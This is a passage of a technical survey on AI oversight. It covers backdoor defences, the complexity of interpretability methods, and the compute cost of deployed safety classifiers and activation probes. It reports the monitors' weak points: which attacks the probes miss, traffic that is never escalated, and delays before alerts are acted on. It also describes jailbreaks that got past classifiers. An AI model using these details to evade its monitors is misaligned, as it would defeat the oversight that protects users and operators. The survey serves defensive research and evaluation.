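For the rule in the second row, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule.

The defender's classifier is as large as the original model, so running it on every input adds at most about 100% to the computation, plus the one-off computation for training it. Getting representative examples of triggers is harder, and access to the weights doesn't provide them. Kaneko tried an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. It produced good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight particular strings, though the defender often needed more examples. With ten strings, most runs failed. The theorem also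 doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

### Correcting the answer without finding the trigger

Sometimes the defender can remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of random line as the reduction for Orthogonal Vectors. If the correct answer is a polynomial of degree 2 in the inputs, with arithmetic modulo a prime, the defender can calculate it from the network's outputs at three other points on a random line through the input.

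The attacker can't make the network fail at such random points without making it fail often. If the network is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three results are right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer then makes an error unlikely. Each attempt takes three forward passes here, and in general one more than the polynomial's degree.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to real-valued inputs and to data that only approximately follow a linear function or a polynomial. Their guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses the input, which the defendability game doesn't allow. The defender doesn't need to see the weights, but has to know that the correct answers have this linear or polynomial structure. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no such method works for every distribution of data. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question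 whether natural language has any structure that would make such a method possible.

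## Finding the parts of a network that explain its behaviour

When a defence flags a suspicious form, the nurse still doesn't know which answers or hidden units led to the dose. As far as anyone knows, identifying them exactly takes exponential time in the worst case, and for some kinds of explanation this is true even of models much simpler than a neural network. Language model researchers mostly use approximations, the fastest of which takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

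### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose a small network decides whether a drug is unsafe for a patient. The form asks whether the patient has kidney disease (x₁), takes a blood thinner (x₂) or is allergic to the drug (x₃). The network computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₃), and outputs "unsafe" if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. One patient has kidney disease and takes a blood thinner but has no allergy, so the form is (1, 1, 0) and the output is "unsafe". We can explain this output in several ways:

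- The smallest change is the fewest answers that someone would have to change to get a different output. Here it is one, because (0, 1, 0) gives "safe".
- A sufficient set is a set of answers that determines the output by itself. The smallest one here is x₁ and x₂ together, since no single answer guarantees "unsafe".
- Counting completions means fixing some answers and counting how many ways of filling in the rest give "unsafe". If we fix x₁ = 1, the count is three out of four.
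- Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the answers. We reveal the patient's answers one at a time in a random order and fill in the rest with coin flips. An answer's Shapley value is the average change in the probability of "unsafe" when we reveal it. This probability starts at 5/8 and ends at 1. The values are 7/24 for x₁, 7/24 for x₂ and −5/24 for x₃, which add up to the total change of 3/8.
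- A sufficient circuit is a set of hidden units that gives the same output as the whole network when we set all the other hidden units to zero. For this patient, h₁ alone is sufficient. A circuit that has to match the network on every form needs h₂ as well, because h₁ doesn't respond to allergies.

### Networks compared with simpler models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard the first three explanations are to find for different kinds of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding results for Shapley values of trees and linear classifiers. The Shapley result for networks follows because a network can represent a linear classifier.

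| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient set | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Compute a Shapley value | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-hard |

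A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, and Σ₂ᵖ is the class one level above NP. None of these results depends on ETH or SETH. Checking a sufficient set is a verification problem, so the lower bounds for verification apply to it too. Finding the smallest such set is probably harder, because someone who guesses the right set still has to prove that it is sufficient.

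A linear classifier adds up the weights of the "yes" answers and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the total is 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ and the output is "unsafe" if it is at least 4. For the form (1, 1, 0), the total is 8, and changing x₁, x₂ or x₃ would lower it by 5, 3 or 2. To find the smallest change that flips the output, we change the answers with the largest effects first, and changing x₁ alone is enough. To find the smallest sufficient set, we fix answers in the same order. With x₁ fixed, the total could still fall to 3, but with x₁ and x₂ fixed, it can't fall below 6. This method doesn't work for a network with hidden layers, because the effect of one answer can depend on the others.

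The answers that a decision tree checks on the way to a leaf always form a sufficient set, so finding one takes no extra work. But some of those answers may be unnecessary, and finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete.

Counting completions for a linear classifier is hard only if the weights have many digits. If the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, a program can keep a table of how many completions reach each total and update it once per answer, which takes about 100,000 steps for 100 answers. For neural networks, counting is hard even when the weights are small, and under standard assumptions it is still hard if the count may be off by a small percentage.

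If a fixed error is acceptable, we can estimate the Shapley value of x₁ by sampling. We pick a random order of the answers and a random form, copy into the form the patient's answers that come before x₁ in that order, and run the network with and without the patient's x₁. If the answers are independent, as the complexity results also assume, the average difference between the two runs is the Shapley value. With 10,000 pairs of runs, or 20,000 forward passes, the typical error is at most one percentage point.

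Barceló and colleagues also showed that, for networks whose weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse.

A combination of even a few simple models can be hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues proved that every task in the table is intractable for a vote between just two linear classifiers. But for a group of decision trees, several of the tasks take polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed.

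In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied models that use a separate small network for each answer and add up the results. With yes/no answers, running each small network on 0 and on 1 turns the whole model into a linear classifier, so finding smallest changes and smallest sufficient sets takes polynomial time. If the inputs can be any number in a range, finding the smallest change is NP-complete, because even finding the highest output of one small network is a verification problem. An additive model's output also can't represent interactions between answers, such as a dose that rises only when two answers are both "yes".

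### Proving that a part is unnecessary

The hospital might want to remove a question from its form without changing any decision. It is easy to confirm that this is safe if the network never reads the answer. If the network does read it, someone has to prove that the answer never affects a decision. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proved that checking this is coNP-complete for models described by logic circuits, even when there are only two possible decisions.

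Proving that a hidden unit is unnecessary is just as hard. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer outputs 1 if the form satisfies some logical formula and 0 otherwise, and the network adds that output to the dose. Setting the unit to zero leaves every dose unchanged exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Testing on real data can understate how much of the input a classifier needs. Simas examined a decision tree that classifies digits from images of 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary across all 4¹⁶ (about four billion) possible images. Simas could prove this without running the tree on every image. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a box of inputs with the same prediction, so comparing pairs of boxes was enough.

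If every combination of answers is possible, a single smallest set of inputs preserves all decisions, and it consists of every input that can change a decision by itself. If some combinations never occur, several sets may work, and deciding whether any set within a given size limit works is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the same kind of question for hidden units. They found that, for a single known input, deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes one forward pass, but there may be exponentially many circuits to check. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

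The search for a sufficient circuit can be intractable even when it is limited to small circuits. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 units out of 1,000, and testing each choice takes a forward pass. If FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can find a sufficient circuit of k units in time F(k) times a fixed power of the network's size, for any function F, even when the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, and the size of the weights are all small.

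Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit that is at most a fixed number of units larger than the smallest one, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. The problem remains hard for randomised algorithms that are usually right or usually fast. Finding the smallest group of units whose removal changes the output is hard in the same ways.

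Adolfi and colleagues found a few related tasks that are much easier:

- To find units that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another, we can run the network once on each input and compare the values.
- To check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of 20 particular units, we can try all the combinations, which takes about a million forward passes for one input. The number of passes doesn't depend on how many other units the network has.
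- To find a sufficient circuit with at least one unit that it can't do without, we can use binary search.

To run the binary search, we put the hidden units in any order and consider keeping only the first j of them. Keeping all of them gives the right output. If keeping none gives a wrong one, at some point adding a single unit must turn a wrong output into a right one. We find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 forward passes for a million units. The units kept at that point form a sufficient circuit. The last unit added is vital to it, but the others may be unnecessary.

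Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and argue that popular automated methods find roughly this kind. For example, a method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tries removing one component at a time and leaves it out if the model's behaviour barely changes. The method runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't find the smallest circuit in general, and its results are reliable only for the inputs tested. Adolfi and colleagues' theorems concern only the worst case, so trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easier. The researchers think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

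### Circuits with proofs

Several degrees of minimality lie between a quasi-minimal circuit and the smallest one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates them with six units that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1", and the output combines all six values with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂. In the table, a check is a test of whether one circuit matches the network.

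| Guarantee | Example of a circuit | Checks needed for k units |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one particular unit breaks the circuit | Units 1 to 5 | About log₂ k |
| Removing any single unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 | On the order of k² |
| Removing any group of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 | About k, if adding units never breaks a working circuit |
| No smaller circuit works | Unit 1 | Exponentially many in the worst case |

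The circuit of units 1, 2 and 3 shows why removing units one at a time isn't enough. Removing unit 2 or unit 3 alone gives a wrong output, but removing both leaves unit 1, which gives the correct output by itself.

Hadad and colleagues also use groups of units where every working circuit must include at least one unit from each group. The smallest set that includes at least one unit from each known group can't be larger than the smallest working circuit. If that set works as a circuit, no working circuit is smaller.

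They used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check circuits on whole regions of inputs. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, then ran the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs always stay close. The next table compares circuits checked only on sample inputs with circuits verified on small boxes around those inputs. The parts are single neurons for the digits and groups of neurons called filters for the other images.

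| Images | Time, samples only | Circuits that hold on the whole region | Time, with verifier | Average size, samples / verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 19% | 10 min | 12.6 / 15.8 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 47% | 50 min | 16.5 / 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 28% | 17 min | 28.9 / 29.6 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 10% | 3 min | 5.8 / 6.8 |

Most of the circuits that passed on samples failed somewhere in the region, even though the regions were small. The verified circuits all hold on the whole region and are only slightly larger than the sample-tested ones. But finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, and the networks are far smaller than language models.

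### Patching one component at a time

For language models, researchers usually measure each component's effect separately. The simplest method is ablation, which sets one component to zero and runs the model again. For k components this takes k + 1 forward passes, including one of the unmodified model.

The component may never be zero in normal use, so a common alternative is activation patching, which replaces the component's value with the one it has on a different prompt. For example, a researcher could run a model on "City: Barcelona, Country:" and replace one neuron's value with its value for "City: Beijing, Country:". If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the neuron probably matters for recalling the country. Recording the replacement values takes one more pass.

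*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, then has 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one would mean processing the whole prompt 2.7 billion times, and would explain the model's behaviour on only one pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from derivatives. Suppose a component has the value a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, and M is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "Spain". The estimated effect of patching is (a′ − a) times the derivative of M with respect to a. If the component has several values, we calculate this product for each one and add them up.

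The method needs a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives for every component at once. This takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes over the prompt, about 900 million times less than patching Chinchilla's neurons one by one.

The estimate is exact if M changes linearly with a, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a network computes the dose as 4 + 20·max(0, h − 1), where h is a hidden unit. If h is 2 on the first form and 0 on the second, patching lowers the dose from 24 to 4, a change of −20. The slope at h = 2 is 20, so attribution patching gives −40. If we swap the forms, the true change is +20, but the slope at h = 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives zero and misses the unit.

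Kramár and colleagues found this second kind of error in attention. When one token receives nearly all the attention, a small change to a query or key has almost no effect, but a large change may shift the attention elsewhere. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear approximation only for later steps. The fix adds less computation than two forward passes.

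Errors can also arise when effects cancel. Suppose a component raises M by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the method overestimates the second effect by 10%, it gives a total of 0.1, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is. Kramár and colleagues reduce such errors by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer.

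They recommend using attribution patching to choose candidates, then patching the top candidates directly. Checking 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 more passes over the prompt and reveals any that aren't important, but it doesn't reveal important components that attribution patching missed. To limit that risk, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

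### How well the estimates agree with direct patching

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with direct patching on 14 combinations of models and tasks, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The average error for the five most important components varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

They also tested a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes. It can be applied once or in several smaller steps. The name task in the table is to complete sentences like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

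| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Pythia (410 million), names | 22% | 47% | 18% |

The correction helps a lot on some tasks but very little on facts, and a single step makes the estimates for Pythia much worse. It also requires smooth activation functions, so it would change nothing in the ReLU example.

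A bigger problem is that the correction needs an extra backward pass for every component, while direct patching needs only one forward pass per component and gives the exact effect. So there seems to be little reason to use the correction if we care about only one output.

The rankings are more useful than the individual estimates. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so attribution patching put roughly 68% to 86% of pairs of components in the right order. For GPT-2 on the name task, it identified 19 of the top 20 attention heads. It ranked the other one 27th instead of 7th because it underestimated that head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

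### Replacing interventions with regression

Another way to reduce errors is integrated gradients, which averages the derivative at several points between a and a′. In the example where h goes from 0 to 2, the derivative is 0 for the first half and 20 for the second, so the average is 10. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, 20. Each additional point requires more forward and backward computation. Researchers often use this method to score the connections between components as well as the components themselves.

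*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that uses no backward passes. It records the components' values on many inputs, then uses linear regression to predict the values of later components from those of earlier ones. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the nonzero ones give the circuit's connections.

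On 17 tasks with small transformers whose true circuits are known, CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task and got 3.2 connections wrong, counting both missing and extra ones. Integrated gradients took 49.1 seconds and got 3.0 wrong, while ordinary attribution patching took 33.7 seconds and got 3.6 wrong. CircuitLasso's regression was therefore about three times faster than integrated gradients at similar accuracy.

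This advantage depends on what we want to explain. The number of steps in the regression is proportional to the square of how many places in the model it covers, whereas a backward pass goes through every layer once. Regression is therefore most attractive for long prompts and a few chosen layers.

CircuitLasso also can't distinguish causes from correlations, because it never changes anything inside the model. In GPT-2, it connected a feature for words like "himself" with one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, probably because the two concepts often appear in the same sentences.

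None of these fast methods guarantees a minimal circuit that is faithful on all inputs. The table shows each method's limitations, with k as the number of components.

| Method | Computation | Minimality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct patching | k + 2 passes per pair of prompts | Not guaranteed, since it tests components separately | Exact single effects, on tested inputs only |
| Attribution patching | About 3 passes per pair of prompts | Not guaranteed | Approximate effects, on tested inputs only |
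| Regression | One pass per input, then a linear fit | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed even on tested inputs |
| Binary search | About log₂ k passes per input | Only one unit is known to be vital | Tested inputs only |
| Removing units with a verifier | About k verifications | No removable group, under the condition above, but a smaller circuit may exist | All inputs in the chosen region |

### Training sparse dictionaries

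A circuit made of neurons can be hard to understand even if it is correct, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, translates the neurons' values into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The dictionary is a small network trained to reconstruct the original values from the active features as accurately as possible.

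Circuit discovery takes more computation with larger dictionaries. With 30,000 features in each of two layers, CircuitLasso has to search 900 million possible connections. It was still faster than a patching method on a model with 9 billion parameters, taking 107 seconds rather than 908 to find the features relevant to predicting people's professions. Both figures exclude the time spent training the dictionaries, which Yin and colleagues took from earlier projects.

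One of these was Gemma Scope, released by Google DeepMind in 2024. It contains more than 400 dictionaries, covering every layer of the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and parts of a larger one. The developers reported that the project stored about 20 pebibytes of neuron values and used more than 20% of the compute for training GPT-3. That is roughly 6 × 10²² operations, enough to run the 9-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens. This compute is spent only once, so it would add about 1% to the compute for running that model on 350 trillion tokens.

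The reconstruction isn't perfect, so a circuit made of features describes a different network from the one people use, and the difference can be large. In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced the model's internal values with the dictionary's reconstruction, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

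## What oversight adds to the cost of running a model

Companies that publish the overhead of overseeing their language models mostly use classifiers, not proofs or circuits. These classifiers are probes or other language models that score how likely an exchange is to be harmful. Reported overheads for whole systems range from about 5% to 24%, although some newer designs probably add less.

### The overhead formula

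Let F be the compute for one forward pass. Suppose a company runs a monitor that takes m on every pass, and a more expensive check that takes M on a fraction q of the passes. It also spends D on a one-off analysis, then runs the model for V passes. The overhead is

(m + qM + D/V) / F

For a model with 7 billion parameters, F is about 14 billion operations, and the three terms could look like this:

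- A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 values in one layer by a weight and adds up the results. This takes about 8,200 operations, less than a millionth of a forward pass.
- A second model of the same size that reads 1% of the traffic adds 1%.
- A one-off analysis that takes as much compute as training adds 100% if the model later processes three times as many tokens as it did in training, and 10% if it processes thirty times as many.

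The last figures assume that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and running the model takes 2, so training takes as much compute as three forward passes per training token. The earlier count of 5n² operations for a dense layer was lower because it left out adding up the derivatives from different training inputs. ARC's proposed explanations could take as much compute as training, or more.

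If a model processes thirty times as many tokens as it was trained on, the three terms add up to about 11%, nearly all of it from the one-off analysis. But a model that the company replaces after a few months may never process that many.

M depends a lot on how the reviewer works. Suppose a conversation has 20 equal chunks, and a reviewer of the model's own size rereads everything so far after each one. It processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 chunks, so the overhead is 1,050%, compared with 100% if it read each chunk once. Storing the intermediate values from earlier chunks avoids nearly all of this repetition. If the reviewer writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, those tokens also add to M. Reading usually costs less per operation than writing, because hardware can process many tokens of an existing text together.

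### Classifiers that check everything

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes two smaller models that guard a Claude model. One checks the user's message, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it at any token. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content, in this case about chemical weapons.

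The two classifiers add 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They process all the traffic, so the whole 23.7% counts toward m in the formula. The researchers calculated the figure by applying estimated costs per token to a random sample of real queries, assuming an efficient implementation.

With classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model give information it would normally refuse, and these used techniques that were absent from the training data. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

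The paper measured the 23.7% overhead on a different system from the one in its better-known human test. In that test, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a field, and nobody found one that got the model to answer all ten target questions. They were attacking an earlier prototype, whose classifiers came from the same large model that they guarded, and which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

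These classifiers detect whether an exchange resembles the forbidden examples more than the permitted ones. A 95% success rate on a collection of jailbreaks doesn't guarantee anything about a new one. Even if each new attempt had only a 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also couldn't realistically replace the tests with a proof, because "harmful" has no formal definition and the classifiers are themselves language models, far beyond what complete verifiers can handle.

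### Escalating only what looks suspicious

A company can save most of this compute by running the large classifier only on exchanges that a smaller one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next classifiers, which use this design.

The first design was a single classifier that judged each answer together with the question. It took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. The next design added a screening classifier about a third of the size, which passed roughly 10% of the traffic to the full-size one. If the full-size classifier uses M compute per exchange, the two together use M/3 + 0.1M, or about 0.43M, and the screening accounts for 77% of it.

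The final version replaces the screening classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's internal values. Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 values, compared with 8 billion for a classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to roughly 0.055M, an eighth of the previous figure.

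In the table, a serious vulnerability is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, compared with the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
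| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older pair's overhead, not the overhead on the guarded model. If the older pair added about 24%, the newest system would add about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because both the classifiers and the models they guard changed between the two papers.

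Cunningham and colleagues measured the last refusal rate by running the system in the background on a month of real traffic. The full-size classifier keeps the rate so low, because the whole system refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe escalated. However, exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate get no further check, so the system can't correct the probe's misses.

The evidence that the newest system is the most secure is weaker than it looks in the table. At the oldest system's rate, we would expect 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

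### Probes for Gemini

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their development. The probes tested in the paper check only the user's input and use the internal values of a single layer near the middle of the model.

The simplest design, a linear probe that averages its scores over all the tokens, missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.01% of the average. The researchers' preferred probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower the score.

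They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same requests. All the test sets differed in some way from the training data.

| Test requests | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests, wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
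| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had rewritten, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model. Its weighted average error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. The weighting counts wrongly flagging an ordinary request ten times as much as missing an attack. This makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but the average doesn't show how often both methods miss the harder attacks.

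Passing only the uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the lower error may be due to chance, but the saving is not. Kramár and colleagues say that having a comparably capable model check every interaction could double the cost of a service. At a fiftieth of that added cost, the overhead would be about 2%.

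Training a probe is a one-off cost. A probe trained on very long prompts as well as short ones was about as accurate as the preferred probe, but cost 22 times as much to train because the model's internal values no longer fit in the chips' memory. The extra cost hardly matters to a company that trains one probe and uses it for a year, but it matters more when researchers compare many designs, as they did here, training each one 100 times from different random starting points.

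A low score from one of these probes means the request doesn't look like the attacks in the training set. It can't establish that the answer will be harmless, because the probe runs before the model writes the answer. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### From operations to hardware

A probe's real overhead can be thousands of times larger than its operation count suggests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of a probe built at Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, so it takes roughly 700,000 operations per token. The model it monitors uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, or about 46 billion operations. By this count, the overhead is 0.0015%.

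With 64 simultaneous users and the model running on four graphics cards, the probe lowered the number of tokens produced per second by 4.8%, because the system has to schedule the probe's work alongside the model's and hold back each token until the probe has scored it. Giving the probe a fifth card cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per card was then about 20% lower than without the probe. One such card could perhaps serve several copies of the model.

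To train and test the probe, the researchers split conversations between users and AI agents into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each chunk by answering a series of questions about the company's policy. The probe flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set and 5.4% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a much larger language model that judged each chunk in a single step, flagged 72.7% of the harmful chunks when calibrated to the same false alarm target.

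This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on a million labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, while Kimi K3 received only a written policy. The researchers also left out chunks that the labelling model couldn't classify, which are probably the hardest. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. So the probe is good at predicting the labels that the labelling model would give to conversations like those in the probe's training data. Any mistake in the labels or the policy carries over to the probe.

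Producing the labels also takes compute. Running the guarded model once on the 2.1 billion training tokens takes 2.1 billion forward passes, about 0.2% of the compute for serving a trillion tokens. In addition, each chunk required several calls to the labelling model.

### Reviewing what agents do

OpenAI's overhead is higher, probably because its monitors investigate long records of agents' actions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. The company says it won't bill customers for this, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

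OpenAI's system covers reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which capable models use tools, and all tool use by its Astra model. Probes score every token a model generates and escalate possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators check the agent's actions, and its written reasoning where available, for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers: probes, a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to the cases that remain after these layers.

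If the probes take almost no compute, qM must account for nearly all of the 20%. With that much compute, a reviewer the same size as the model could read about a fifth of everything the model processes, or investigate a much smaller share at much greater length.

An investigator can trace what an agent did over a whole session, which goes beyond comparing an exchange with labelled examples. Its verdict is still a language model's judgement of one record of events, and can't show that the agent would behave well in a different situation. The investigator also never examines activity that the probes fail to escalate.

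### Delays

The overhead formula doesn't include the time users or operators spend waiting for a verdict. In Alfano and colleagues' tests with 64 users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the probe shared a card with the model. Most people would hardly notice the extra delay in a single answer, but an agent that calls the model 1,000 times in a row would take about a minute and a half longer.

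A company can avoid the delay by running the probe separately and letting it lag behind the model, but the alarm may then come too late. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that can run a probe this way or as part of generation, where it can stop a request before the next token. If the probe runs as part of generation, the operator can set a time limit and decide whether the model continues or stops when no score arrives in time.

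Small delays in acting on a classifier's verdict can matter. In the test of Anthropic's first classifiers, one report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to decide whether the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't be sure. An agent that generates 100 tokens per second could produce 360,000 tokens in that hour. Responding within an hour may be fast enough to stop a slow intrusion, but not to prevent a single destructive command.

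### People's time

Reviewing alerts can easily cost more than computing them. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and screens them with a probe that has the same error rates as the Gemini probe on ordinary requests and short attacks. It would flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 harmless requests. If a person spent five minutes on each alert, the review would take about 590 hours, and only one alert in 78 would be real. Having a language model check the alerts first would remove most of this work, but the reviewers would never see any attacks it wrongly dismissed.

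Anthropic's classifiers refuse automatically, which avoids the review. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million queries lead to 500 refusals, and any mistaken ones block users with legitimate questions. A false alarm in OpenAI's system could be more disruptive, because it can interrupt several teams and halt a training run. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it secured its systems and extended its monitoring, and the 20% doesn't include that delay.

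Testing a monitor also takes people's time. The 1,700 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's newest system are counted once, like D in the formula, but they apply to only one combination of probe, classifier and guarded model. A probe depends on the internal values of the model it was trained on, so when the company replaces that model, it has to train a new probe and repeat at least some of the testing.
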